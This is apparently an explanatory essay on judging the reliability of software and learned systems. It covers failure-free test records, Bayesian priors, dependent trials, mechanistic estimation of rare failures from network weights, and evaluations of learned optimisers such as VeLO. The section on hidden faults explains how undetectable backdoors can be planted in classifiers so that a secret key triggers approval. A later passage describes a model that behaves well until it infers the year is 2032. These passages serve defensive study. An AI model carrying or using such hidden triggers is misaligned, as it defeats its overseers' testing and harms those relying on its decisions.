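People often trust a system because it has worked every time so far. To judge such a record, they need to know only how many cases the system has handled and whether each result was correct. The same calculation therefore works for a neural network, a hand-written program or a machine that nobody can describe with equations. Engineers who assess software for aircraft and nuclear plants worked out most of the theory long before learned systems were widely used.

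### The 3/n rule

Suppose that a system fails on a randomly chosen case with probability p, and that the trials are independent, so the result of one does not change the chance of failure in the next. The chance of n successes in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is large, a long run of successes would be a remarkable coincidence. The 95% bound is the value of p at which the record would have only a 5% chance:

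(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is almost exactly −p, so np is about log 20, or 3, and the bound is about 3/n. It is 3% after 100 trials without a failure and 3 in a million after a million trials. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6, and for 99.9% it becomes 6.9. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9% therefore takes about 2.3 times as many trials, while reducing the bound tenfold at the same confidence takes ten times as many.

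Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, give the example of a standby system that handles 4,602 demands (occasions on which it has to act) without failing. They state that this supports a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 with 99% confidence. The formula requires one more demand, 4,603, because a system with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 would pass 4,602 demands with probability 1.0009%, slightly above the 1% that 99% confidence allows. The published figure matches a Bayesian version of the calculation that starts by treating all failure rates from 0 to 1 as equally likely, which has the same effect as adding one success to the record.

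The 99% describes the test, but it is easy to misread as the probability that the system is good. Suppose engineers train 1,000 candidate networks, one that never fails and 999 that each fail on one case in 1,000. About ten of the 999 will pass a test of 4,602 cases by luck, so a network that passes has only about a 9% chance of being the one that never fails.

Bishop and colleagues also assume that test cases occur with the same frequencies as in real use, and that the oracle, the person or program that judges each result, never makes a mistake. An oracle that misses half of all failures at random doubles the bound. If it always misses one kind of failure, no number of tests will reveal that kind.

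When a system fails during testing, engineers usually fix the fault and start counting again from zero. Salako and Muhammad (2025) argue in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* that it is more cautious to keep the failure in the count and assume that the fix changed nothing. A target that takes 4,602 demands with no failures then takes 9,229 with one failure and 46,239 with nine. The same caution makes sense when engineers retrain a network after each failure. If retraining never improves a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, about one restarted test in a hundred will still finish without a failure.

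### Targets of one in a billion

The requirement for civil airliners is far stricter, usually less than one catastrophic failure in 10⁹ hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this is not excessive, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

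Also in 1993, the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli worked out, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, what it would take to test for such a target. They considered a system that may fail with probability 10⁻⁹ during a ten-hour mission. Its average time to failure is about 10¹⁰ hours, so a tester would wait 1.14 million years, on average, to see one failure. Running 10,000 copies at once would shorten the wait to 114 years. By the 3/n rule, a failure-free record that establishes the target with 95% confidence would take three times as long, or 342 years. Driverless cars need such long records because the same arithmetic applies to road miles.

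Repairing faults as they appear would take too long to reach the target failure rate. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to test data from one program, in which each repair cut the failure rate to about a quarter. On that trend, reaching the target would take 23 repairs, and the last fault alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. The faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first, so later repairs reduce the failure rate by less. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large software systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. Training a network probably follows a similar pattern, because a rare kind of case contributes little to the average loss that training reduces.

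Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that receive few inputs in use. If a system receives K inputs per hour and may fail with probability P in a mission of t hours, the tester needs about Kt/P inputs to see one failure. The length of the test depends on the number of inputs rather than the hours of use they represent, so a short test of such a system can cover centuries of operation. The table shows their results for the same target, with each test taking a tenth of a second.

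| Inputs received in use | Expected test time |
|---|---|
| 10 per second | 1.14 million years |
| 1 per minute | 1,900 years |
| 1 per hour | 31.7 years |
| 1 per day | 1.32 years |
| 1 per month | 16 days |

They did not think this would help with flight control, where the system receives ten or more inputs per second. Slower systems also tend to need more computation per input, and the tester has to work out whether each answer is correct.

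### What massive simulation changes

Computers are now much faster, and many learned systems are easy to run in parallel. The top row of the table corresponds to 3.6 × 10¹⁴ inputs. If each test of a small control network took ten microseconds, 10,000 processors could run that many tests in about four days.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) agree that inexpensive simulation has made very extensive testing feasible, and add that the main doubt then becomes whether the simulator and the oracle are completely trustworthy. Suppose an engineer is 99% sure that a flight simulator includes every condition that matters. Even after endless successful tests, there is still a 1% chance that the aircraft will meet conditions the tests did not cover. That is far above a target of 10⁻⁹, and more runs of the same simulator cannot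 reduce it.

Small learned optimisers largely avoid this difficulty. Running one on a sample problem is the real task, and a program can check the result by measuring the loss or the gradient. Sambharya and Stellato's experiments, with up to a billion short runs, show that the computation is feasible. The remaining question is whether the sample problems resemble future ones.

For an optimiser that trains large language models, each trial is a complete, expensive training run. If 30 such runs all succeed, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is still 9.5%. Engineers could instead run millions of trials on tiny models, but they would need a reason to believe that success on tiny models carries over to large ones.

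### The chance of surviving as long again

Users want to know how likely the system is to keep working, but a confidence bound does not directly measure this. Littlewood and Strigini calculated this probability with Bayesian statistics, in which an assessor starts with a prior (a probability distribution expressing beliefs before the test) and updates it using the results.

Let λ be the unknown failure rate per hour. The chance of running for t₀ hours without a failure is e^(−λt₀). If the assessor starts with no preference among failure rates, the updated distribution for λ is t₀e^(−λt₀). The chance of surviving a further t hours is e^(−λt) averaged over this distribution, which is

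t₀/(t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the chance of survival is one half. After 1,000 hours without a failure, the system has a 99% chance of surviving the next ten hours, a 91% chance of surviving the next 100, a 50% chance of surviving the next 1,000, and a 0.1% chance of surviving the next million.

Littlewood and Strigini admitted that a complete lack of prior knowledge is unrealistic, so they also considered an assessor with real beliefs. They used a standard family of priors with two adjustable numbers, a and b, which changes the formula to

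((b + t₀)/(b + t₀ + t))ᵃ

They then asked what prior an assessor would need in order to conclude, after 1,000 hours without failure, that the system has a 50% chance of lasting a million hours. One such prior has a = 0.11 and b = 837.2, but it already gives the system a 45.8% chance of lasting that long before the test begins. With a = 0.5 and b = 332,333, the chance before testing is 49.9%, so the test adds only 0.1 percentage points. Very high confidence after a modest test therefore comes almost entirely from the prior.

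### What could supply the prior

For a learned system, one possible source is the record of the training method. Littlewood and Strigini show that if a method has produced n successful products out of n, and the assessor knew nothing beforehand, the chance that the next one succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes give 92%. Software companies rarely have many comparable projects, but engineers can train hundreds of small networks by the same recipe, and 998 successes would give 99.9%. However, success here means meeting the reliability target, and someone would first have to establish that for each earlier network. The new network must also belong to the same population, which becomes doubtful if it is larger or has different training data.

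Engineers might instead combine several networks and let them vote. Littlewood and Strigini warn that separately built programs do not fail independently, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose two networks each fail on 1 input in 1,000. If their failures were independent, both would fail on 1 input in a million. But if all the failures fall within the hardest 1% of inputs, where each network independently fails 10% of the time, both fail on 1 input in 10,000, a hundred times more often. Many of the same inputs are probably hard for networks trained on the same data.

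Mechanical engineers also gain confidence by changing a trusted design one part at a time and by testing it under more stress than it will meet in use. Neither method works well for learned systems. Retraining can change every weight in a network at once, so the old version's record is weak evidence about the new one. Stress testing relies on knowing what makes a case harder, as a heavier load does for a bridge. This is less clear for a classifier, which may recognise a blurred photograph and still misread a sharp one.

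Proof can contribute more. The step-size schedules of Sambharya and colleagues have a computed worst case, so an assessor can rule out errors above a known size for every function in the class before running any tests. Littlewood and Strigini also considered combining all these kinds of evidence, and expected this to justify somewhat stronger claims, but not claims as strong as the most critical systems require.

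In 2011 they found this message still valid, while some requirements had become stricter. A proposed British reactor needed a protection system that would fail on no more than one demand in 10⁹, compared with one in 10⁷ for a reactor designed twenty years earlier. They also corrected readers who cited their paper for a fixed limit on what can be established, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. The limit depends on the system and the available evidence. They complained that nobody was collecting figures on how often a "proved" property turns out to be false. VNN-COMP now does this to some extent for neural networks by penalising verifiers for wrong answers.

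### Conservative Bayesian inference

Even an assessor with good evidence can rarely state a complete prior. Someone might be 99% sure that a failure rate is below 1 in 2,000 but have no view on how the remaining 1% is spread. Bishop and colleagues introduced conservative Bayesian inference for this situation. The assessor states only a few beliefs, and the method gives the worst result that any prior consistent with them would produce.

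Their motivation was a dispute in the early 1990s over the software that would shut down the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in England. The software was supposed to fail on no more than 1 demand in 10,000, but experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. A review of the whole plant showed that 1 in 1,000 would be enough, partly because a simpler hardware system provided a second line of protection, and regulators accepted that figure. Later testing supported it with high confidence. Part of the argument at the time seemed to be that experts who were reasonably confident in the stricter figure could treat the weaker one as certain.

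Bishop and colleagues showed that, without test results, this reasoning requires the expert to be very confident. Under the worst prior, the system fails on every demand whenever the expert's stated belief is wrong. To treat 1 in 1,000 as a safe figure for the probability of failure on a demand, the expert would need to be 99.91% sure that the true probability is no higher than 1 in 10,000.

Test results help quickly at first, because a system that always fails cannot pass even one test. For the assessor who is 99% sure that the failure rate is below 1 in 2,000 (0.0005), the table shows the highest probability of failure on the next demand consistent with that belief. In the last column, the assessor also believes there is a 90% chance that the system has no faults.

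| Demands without failure | One stated belief | Also 90% sure of no faults |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0105 | 0.0100 |
| 50 | 0.00057 | 0.00012 |
| 1,000 | 0.00050 | 0.00003 |

If the assessor states only one belief, the figure can never fall below 0.0005, however long the record is. The assessor hasn't said how far below 0.0005 the failure rate might be, so the worst prior places it at exactly 0.0005.

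A belief that the system may be free of faults removes this floor. A system with no faults will never fail, however long people use it, so confidence that a system is fault-free is the nearest statistical counterpart to a worst-case guarantee. *Conservative Claims about the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2015) studies how far testing can strengthen such a belief. In its example, an assessor is 90% sure that a system is perfect and gives a 5% chance to a failure rate above 1 in 1,000. After 100,000 successes, the worst-case probability of perfection is only 94.7%, and further testing never raises it noticeably, because a perfect system and one with a minute failure rate produce the same record. If the assessor also assumes a particular smooth shape for the prior, the probability becomes 99.9%, but the whole difference comes from that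 assumption, which the tests did not check.

Zhao and colleagues intend this approach for systems simple enough that their designers might have got everything right. A small network with a verified specification could be such a system. It is hard to see what would justify believing the same of a large network whose correct behaviour nobody can fully define.

Salako and Muhammad measured how many more successes this caution requires. They chose three targets that each take 4,602 successes if the assessor treats all failure rates as equally likely. They then kept only the probabilities that this prior assigns to three ranges of failure rate. In the worst case consistent with those probabilities, the targets took between 39,000 and 52,000 successes. The familiar figure of 4,602 therefore depends heavily on details of the prior that few assessors could defend.

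### Trials that are not independent

All these calculations assume independent trials, which is reasonable if the system returns to the same state between demands and the demands are unrelated. But failures often cluster, because a condition that causes one failure may persist. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, examined what happens when an assessor doubts independence.

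They used a model with two parameters: p, the overall probability of failure, and s, the probability that a failure is immediately followed by another. If s equals p, the trials are independent. In general, the probability of a failure after a success is (1 − s)p/(1 − p), which approaches 0 as s approaches 1. The table shows the model's results for a system that fails on 1 demand in 1,000.

| Probability that a failure follows a failure | Chance of passing 4,602 demands |
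|---|---|
| 0.001 (independent) | 1% |
| 0.9 (clusters of ten failures on average) | 63% |
| 1 (every result repeats the first) | 99.9% |

In the last row, the result of the first test determines all the others, so 4,602 successes are worth no more than one.

Salako and Zhao then considered assessors who were fairly confident of independence but allowed a 5% chance that results were positively correlated, as in the lower rows. They calculated the lowest confidence in a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 that was consistent with these beliefs. At first it nearly matched the confidence from the standard calculation. As successes accumulated, the standard figure approached certainty, while the conservative figure rose more slowly, peaked and then fell towards zero.

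The fall occurs because a very long perfect record is unlikely if the trials are independent and the failure rate is not zero. Strongly correlated trials explain the record better, and under the worst prior, only systems with high failure rates have such trials. Few people would hold exactly these beliefs, and preliminary results suggest that the effect is much weaker if the assessor allows for the possibility that the system has no faults. But the mechanism is realistic, because a record can look perfect when the test cases were all easy in the same way or the oracle missed failures. More results from the same test will not correct either problem.

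It is easy to overcount the trials of a learned system. A frozen network that uses no random numbers always gives the same output for the same input, so repeating a case adds no evidence, and running 10,000 copies of the network helps only if they receive different cases. The network may also succeed on slightly altered versions of one problem for the same reason, so these may not be separate trials. Each step of an optimisation run starts where the last one ended, so 500 steps are not 500 independent trials. If the runs are independent of each other, n in the 3/n rule is the number of runs.

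### Faults that someone has hidden

The faults discussed so far have been accidental. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers faults that the people who train a system hide in it on purpose. In its example, a bank pays an outside company to train a program that decides on loan applications. A dishonest company could build in a backdoor that lets anyone with a secret key get an application approved by making a tiny change to it, for instance in the last digits of the amount. The bank would find nothing wrong when it tested the program on held-out applications, because ordinary applications almost never contain the right change.

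Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone can add a backdoor to any classifier so that no efficient test run without the key will find an input on which the altered version behaves differently from the original. "Efficient" has a technical meaning, but in practice it covers any test the bank could realistically run, so more testing would not help. The backdoor is hidden by the same mathematics as digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a key can produce.

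The 3/n rule still holds here. If the bank sees no failures in a million random applications, the failure rate on random applications is below about 3 in a million. But an attacker does not choose applications at random. An accidental fault this rare would hardly matter unless someone discovered how to trigger it.

Goldwasser and colleagues proved a stronger result for two simple training methods, showing that even an inspector with all the weights and the training data cannot efficiently tell whether the network contains a backdoor. This does not extend to every kind of attack. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that if the attacker's secret rule enters training only through the labels of the examples, a defender with the weights and equally many labelled examples can reconstruct the rule.

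Goldwasser and colleagues discuss, as one remedy, checking the training process instead of the finished program. The company would have to prove cryptographically that it had run an agreed procedure with properly random starting values. This could work if the bank specifies the procedure and only needs the company's computers. It is much harder if the bank also relies on the company's expertise to decide how to train the program.

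## Estimating rare failures from a network's weights

Running n trials without a failure provides little evidence about failures much rarer than 1 in n, and proofs about large networks are usually infeasible. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research group, is looking for a method between testing and proof that would estimate a network's failure rate by calculating it from the weights.

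ARC's *Competing with sampling* illustrates the idea with a failure that happens only if three conditions all hold, each with probability one in a million. If the network's structure shows that the conditions are independent, the failure has probability 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating this directly by random sampling would take about 10¹⁸ draws, but estimating the three probabilities separately takes only about 3 million.

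The saving depends entirely on the three conditions being independent. If they all had a single cause, the failure would have probability 10⁻⁶, a trillion times higher. Sampling each condition separately would give the same results in either case, so the claim of independence has to come from a correct understanding of the network.

ARC cares about such tiny probabilities because a distribution shift can make a rare event common. In *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) gives the example of a model that behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. To trigger the bad behaviour, testers would need fake documents good enough to fool the model. With a reliable estimator, they would need only a random mixture of documents with a small chance of fooling it, even a chance too small to show up in practical testing.

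### What makes an estimate mechanistic

ARC calls an estimate mechanistic if it follows from the structure of a computation and never assumes that untested inputs resemble tested ones. The term has no formal definition, but ARC gives an example from number theory. A whole number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score of the numbers up to 2³⁰.

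Suppose someone checks 1,000 random numbers and their scores add up to −20. Sampling estimates the average score as −20/1,000, or −0.02. A mechanistic estimate might instead assume that the two scores are equally common and that one number's score is unrelated to another's. The 1,000 known scores then carry no information about the rest, so the estimate is −20/2³⁰, or about −0.00000002.

The assumption is good here. The Riemann hypothesis, for which Claude produced a machine-checked proof in November 2026, implies that in the long run the average shrinks almost as fast as it would for fair coin flips. The average of 2³⁰ fair flips is typically about 0.00003 from zero, so the sampler's −0.02 is nearly all noise.

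ARC calls this reasoning deductive because it derives the answer from premises about how the computation works, whereas sampling generalises from cases. The reasoning is still weaker than proof because its premises can include unproved assumptions of independence. ARC believes that when such an assumption fails, it fails for a structural reason, which someone could give to the estimator as advice.

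The matching sampling principle is ARC's conjecture that mechanistic estimates can always do at least as well as sampling. Write M_θ(c, x) for the output of a network with weights θ on a random input x, where c is a context that fixes which question is being asked. The conjecture is that every network design has a mechanistic estimator G, and every choice of weights has an explanation π, not much longer than the weights themselves, such that for every tolerance ε

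E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x(M_θ(c, x))]

Here E stands for an average and Var for a variance. The right-hand side is the expected squared error from averaging 1/ε² random samples, and G may take only about as long as running those samples. With ε = 0.01, for example, G has to be as accurate as averaging 10,000 samples, in roughly the time it takes to run them. The context c is included because π could just contain the answer if there were only one question. ARC therefore requires π to be useful for questions chosen at random.

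The principle requires only that an estimator match sampling, because some networks behave almost randomly, and for those no method can do much better than checking cases. ARC expects an estimator that at least matches sampling on every network to do much better than sampling on trained networks, which have more structure to exploit.

### Following a distribution through one layer

ARC's main method so far is cumulant propagation. It describes the distribution of inputs by a list of numbers, called cumulants, and calculates how each layer changes them. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order cumulants are the variances and covariances. Cumulants of third and higher order are all zero for a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, so they measure departures from it.

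A layer first forms weighted sums of its inputs and then applies a function such as the ReLU to each sum. If the inputs have means μ and covariance matrix Σ, the sums formed with weight matrix W have exactly means Wμ and covariance matrix WΣWᵀ.

For the ReLU, the simplest approach treats each weighted sum z as Gaussian. If z has mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

average of ReLU(z) = μΦ(μ/σ) + σφ(μ/σ)
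average of ReLU(z)² = (μ² + σ²)Φ(μ/σ) + μσφ(μ/σ)

where φ is the standard bell curve and Φ is the area under it to the left of a given point. With μ = 0 and σ = 1, the output has mean 0.399 and mean square 0.5, so its variance is 0.5 − 0.399² = 0.341. For the covariance of two neurons, the program multiplies the old covariance by each neuron's probability of being active. If both have mean 0 and variance 1, a covariance of 0.1 becomes 0.1 × ½ × ½ = 0.025. The exact figure is 0.0258.

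Errors enter at the next layer, because the outputs of a ReLU are not Gaussian. Take two independent standard Gaussian inputs and the small network

y = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₂))

The difference inside the outer ReLU has mean 0 and variance 2 × 0.341 = 0.682, so its standard deviation is 0.826. Treating it as Gaussian gives an average output of 0.826 × 0.399 = 0.329. The true average is 0.282, so the estimate is 17% too high. One reason is that the difference is exactly zero a quarter of the time, which never happens with a Gaussian. The third cumulant is zero by symmetry and so gives no correction, but correcting for the fourth lowers the estimate to 0.313.

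Wide layers make the problem much smaller, because a sum of many independent terms is nearly Gaussian. If the outer ReLU received the sum of 128 such differences instead of one, the simple estimate would be off by only about 0.04%.

### Results for untrained networks

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) proved a theorem about this method in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a plain network in which every neuron feeds every neuron of the next layer. The theorem covers MLPs with n neurons per layer, random weights and Gaussian inputs. Sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε² to reach a mean squared error of ε², because it needs 1/ε² runs and each takes about n² multiplications per layer. Their best algorithm takes time proportional to n/ε², a factor of n less.

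The theorem assumes a fixed number of layers, polynomial functions in place of ReLUs, and a target error ε² of order 1/n² or smaller. Smaller targets require higher-order cumulants. If the program applied the covariance rule to variances as well, it would calculate 0.25 in the example above instead of 0.341. When Wu and colleagues tested a version with shortcuts of this kind, its error stopped shrinking as the networks became wider.

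They also tested ReLU networks of width 256, using about 17 billion samples per network to establish the true averages. With two hidden layers, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000. With four, the factor was between 10 and 100, and sometimes higher. With eight, the version that tracked fourth-order cumulants did worse than sampling. These comparisons are for equal amounts of arithmetic. In running time, the new method is often slower than sampling because nobody has yet optimised the code.

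The test on rare events is the most relevant to failure rates. Wu and colleagues took networks with four hidden layers and replaced the last ReLU with a unit that outputs 1 if its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output is a probability. They gave their method about as much computation as 5,695 random samples require. With that many samples, sampling does worse than guessing zero once the probability falls below 1 in 5,695. The mechanistic estimate had a typical error of under 30% for probabilities 100 times lower, around 2 in a million. It beat every alternative they tried until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times lower.

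This is strong evidence that weights can reveal failures that tests would miss. But the 30% is an average over many random networks, so it guarantees nothing about any particular one. A bound from random testing is weaker but requires no assumption about how the weights were produced.

The other weakness of cumulant methods is their accuracy on deep networks. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error grows as (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers and K the highest order of cumulant tracked, whereas sampling error does not grow with depth. A public contest in 2026 supported this. On random networks 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep, the best entries in the first phase mostly used variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. For the second phase, the organisers made the networks four times wider and half as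 deep to give cumulant methods a better chance.

Learned optimisers would be a hard case even with random weights. A run of 500 steps amounts to a network at least 500 layers deep that uses the same weights at every step. ARC expects networks that reuse their weights to be much harder than ordinary ones, because intricate structure can arise in them by chance.

### Trained networks

The 2026 result covers only untrained networks. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares it to the base case of a proof by induction, where the missing inductive step is to handle each training update. Training can make particular high-order cumulants important, and a method that tracks only the low-order ones will miss them. In 2025 ARC reported partial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer and only the final weights trained. No later result for fully trained networks had been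 found by early December 2026.

ARC's *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny trained networks, shows how large the gap is. The best-studied ones take a sequence of random numbers and output the position of the second largest.

| Weights | Length of sequence | Accuracy | Best estimate of accuracy from the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | Over 99.99% | Nearly exact |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | About as efficient as sampling |
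| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | Not competitive with sampling |

The smallest network divides the input plane into a few regions and is linear on each. Its answers are wrong only in two thin wedges beside the line where the two numbers are equal. The wedges have a combined angle of about 1/2,048 of a radian, and inputs are equally likely to lie in any direction, so the error rate is 1/(2,048 × 2π), or about 1 in 13,000. This is very close to the measured rate. Sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs to get as close.

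This approach fails for the 432-weight network, which has far too many regions. The researchers worked out what several of its 16 memory neurons do. One stores the largest number so far, excluding the most recent. They used the same idea to build a larger and better network by hand, which is 99% accurate. But this partial understanding has not been enough to predict how often the original network fails, because most of the other neurons have dense connections that nobody has explained, and the small errors in the approximate descriptions add up. ARC would consider it a "major research breakthrough" to match sampling on this network.

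Methods that exploit the structure of the network have helped a little on small language models. Hilton describes tests on models with one to four layers, where the rare event was the model giving a particular word as its top prediction. These events had probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and each method could use about as much computation as running the model 100,000 times.

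The best structural method split the model's final internal state on each run into two parts and recombined parts from different runs as if they were independent, so a thousand runs yield a million combinations. It did better than plain sampling but worse than importance sampling, in which testers choose inputs that make the event more likely and then correct for that choice. For instance, if they make an input ten times as common as it is in use, each failure on it counts as a tenth of a failure. Importance sampling doesn't require understanding how the network works, but it can only find triggers that its search can produce.

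### Short proofs from partial understanding

Understanding a network can also shorten a proof about it. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to output the largest number in a short list, then proved lower bounds on their accuracy with 102 different proof strategies.

The longest proof consists of running the network on every possible list. For four numbers from 0 to 63, that takes about 17 million runs and gives the exact accuracy. The network works by attending most to the largest number and copying it to the output, so a shorter proof can check only that the attention and copying are strong enough in the worst cases. This takes far less computation but proves a lower accuracy, because it assumes that the worst cases for the different parts occur together, which may never happen. Gross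 and colleagues found that shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the network, and that a more faithful account of the network gave tighter bounds.

The main obstacle was noise, meaning small deviations from the idealized mechanism with no apparent pattern. Suppose an explanation leaves out 100 terms, each of size 0.01. A proof has to allow for the case where they all have the same sign, which gives a total error of 1. If their signs are unrelated, the total is typically around 0.1. ARC's estimates treat the signs as unrelated, so they can be much closer to the truth than a proof of similar length, but they can be wrong if the signs are related.

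### Known mechanisms inside learned optimisers

In *Reverse engineering learned optimizers reveals known and novel mechanisms*, Maheswaranathan, Sussillo and colleagues (2021) examined the inner workings of recurrent optimisers they had trained on three simple kinds of problem: fitting straight-line relationships, minimising the Rosenbrock function (a curved valley), and training a small classifier.

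The researchers recognised several known techniques in the optimisers. One was momentum, which keeps a running total of past gradients and shrinks it by a fixed factor at each step. To look for it, the researchers approximated the network's memory with a linear system near a point where the memory stops changing, and calculated how fast each component fades. Some components behaved just as momentum does. The optimisers also limited their response to very large gradients and changed their step sizes during a run. Another mechanism, which adapted the step size to the gradients, was new.

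This makes the optimisers' success much less mysterious and gives some reason to expect them to work on problems where momentum works. Momentum's convergence proofs do not apply to them, however, because the match is approximate. The earlier rule with the small constant error would also look like gradient descent in this kind of analysis. Ruling out such an error would require analysing the unexplained remainder, which is the sort of term that made the compact proofs loose.

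### Whether anyone can find the explanations

Under the matching sampling principle, an explanation exists, but it is of little use if finding it takes longer than the age of the universe. ARC therefore has a stronger version, in which a second program runs alongside training and builds the explanation in about the same time as training takes. This would roughly double the computation, which ARC considers well worth it to avoid a catastrophe. The idea is plausible because training adds structure in small steps, but it is a conjecture, and no such program has been built for these networks. ARC concedes that it does not fully understand a single non-trivial case of finding and using structure, and that continued failure on simple examples would be a "huge red flag".

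Cryptography gives a more specific reason for doubt. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no one can learn more from its code than from running it. If a network's weights were scrambled like this, no analysis of the finished network could do better than testing. ARC again proposes watching the training and recording each structure as it forms. That could help a company that trains its own models, but it would help the bank in the earlier example much less, because ARC's estimator does not check the explanations it receives and a dishonest supplier could provide a false one.

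In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of the startup Goodfire estimated that about 70% of neurons in a sample from GPT-2 XL, an early language model, have one main meaning. In 2023 he could interpret only 1.7% of the model's neurons. Others doubt that any account of a large network can be complete. In Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied that a complete picture will be hard to guarantee, since a harmless-looking neuron could contribute to something harmful when it fires together with another. ARC agrees that people will probably never understand a whole network, so it wants explanations that only a program has to read, possibly as long as the network itself. People would not need to understand these explanations, but the 432-weight network shows that the technical problem remains.

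Real inputs raise a further difficulty, because no formula describes the questions people ask a chatbot. ARC would learn the distribution of these inputs from samples and keep the mechanistic analysis for the network, because training may have shaped the network to look good to its testers, while nothing has shaped the world that way. ARC has done little work on this so far. The difficulty is less serious for small learned optimisers, whose practice problems often come from a known random formula. For an optimiser that trains language models, the inputs include gradients calculated from real text, so any estimate would also depend on a learned description of that text.

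## Experiments that tested trained systems outside their experience

To find out how a trained system behaves outside its training, researchers have to test it on cases that differ from that training in a known way. They have done this with learned optimisers, game-playing programs and weather models.

### VeLO and its limits

In *VeLO*, Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022) tried to produce a general-purpose optimiser through very large-scale training. They trained it for about four weeks on between 1,000 and 4,000 of Google's machine-learning chips, or roughly 4,000 chip-months in total. A program randomly generated the training problems, which included training image classifiers, language models and even other learned optimisers. Users enter only the number of steps they plan to run and do not have to choose a step size.

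Metz and colleagues first compared VeLO with Adam on 83 small tasks that resembled the practice problems. They tried 15 step sizes for Adam and kept the best. VeLO reached a lower loss on all 83 tasks, and on about half of them Adam would have needed more than four times as many steps to match it. They then tested VeLO on tasks less like the practice problems.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Two types of network absent from the practice problems | At least as good as hand-written methods with a tuned step size |
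| Network that predicts the energy of crystals | 46,000 steps beat 184,000 steps of the usual method |
| Same network, 200,000 steps or more | Worse than the usual method |
| Image model with 650 million parameters | Behind an Adam set-up that engineers had tuned for over a year |
| Language model with 8 billion parameters | Unstable, and behind an untuned hand-written method |
| Simulated four-legged robot learning to walk | Behind Adam with one training method; with another, the robot only stood still |

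The problems VeLO was trained on explain most of this pattern. Few involved networks with as many as 25 million parameters, and none ran for more than about 200,000 steps. VeLO handled models several times larger than those networks, but its performance declined beyond about 500 million parameters.

Another, less obvious limit is that VeLO was trained only on runs that began from random weights and that it had optimised from the start. When Metz and colleagues switched to VeLO partway through a run that another optimiser had started, the loss jumped at once.

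### The independent test

If the 83 tasks were a random sample of those people care about, VeLO's 83 wins would, by the 3/n rule, put the share of tasks on which it loses to Adam below about 3.6%. *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues, 2023) compared the two optimisers on four larger tasks from MLCommons, a standard benchmark, measuring how long each took to reach a set target. Adam, with default settings, reached all four training targets. VeLO reached one, taking 13,215 seconds compared with Adam's 9,277.

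The planned number of steps also needed tuning. When Rezk and colleagues entered 75% of the original number, VeLO missed the target it had reached before but reached a different one.

The two evaluations conflict less than they appear to. Metz and colleagues had also tested VeLO on six MLCommons tasks, and on five it matched or beat the best of 20 Adam runs with different settings. They compared the loss after a given number of steps, which ignores the extra time each VeLO step takes. But VeLO also lost to Adam when Rezk and colleagues counted steps instead of seconds. Rezk and colleagues suggest that their Adam had a better schedule for shrinking its step size, and that VeLO did not carry over well to these tasks. With only four tasks, it is hard to separate the two explanations.

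VeLO did better on data held back from training. On the image task, it correctly classified 72.9% of the held-back images, against 69.9% for Adam. Rezk and colleagues think this was partly an accident. VeLO fitted the training images less closely, which helps on tasks where a close fit does harm.

### Better transfer from less practice

Celo2, which was trained for 4.5 GPU-hours on tiny images, generalizes better than VeLO. In one test, Moudgil and colleagues used Celo2 to train an image classifier for 50,000 steps, 25 times as long as the longest run in its own training. Celo2 reached VeLO's final loss in about half the steps, even though VeLO's training had included the same image collection and type of network. When training programs to play Atari games, Celo2 roughly matched a tuned AdamW, while VeLO stopped improving at a much lower score.

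The explanation seems to lie in Celo2's design, which rescales every update to a standard size and leaves the step size to the user. The network therefore never has to set the step size for a model much larger than any it was trained on. In a simplified version that Moudgil and colleagues tested on a small language model, removing the rescaling raised the loss from 3.81 to 3.96. Training the network without random changes to the scale of the problems raised it to 4.42. These are large differences for a language model, and neither change affects how much training the network receives.

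Huang and colleagues improved Celo2 further by using longer practice runs. Their version beat AdamW on every task they tried. It also beat Muon, a strong recent hand-written method, on language models with 30 million and 124 million parameters, but Muon did better at 1.3 billion. They acknowledge that good hand-written optimisers still carry over better from one model size to another.

### Go
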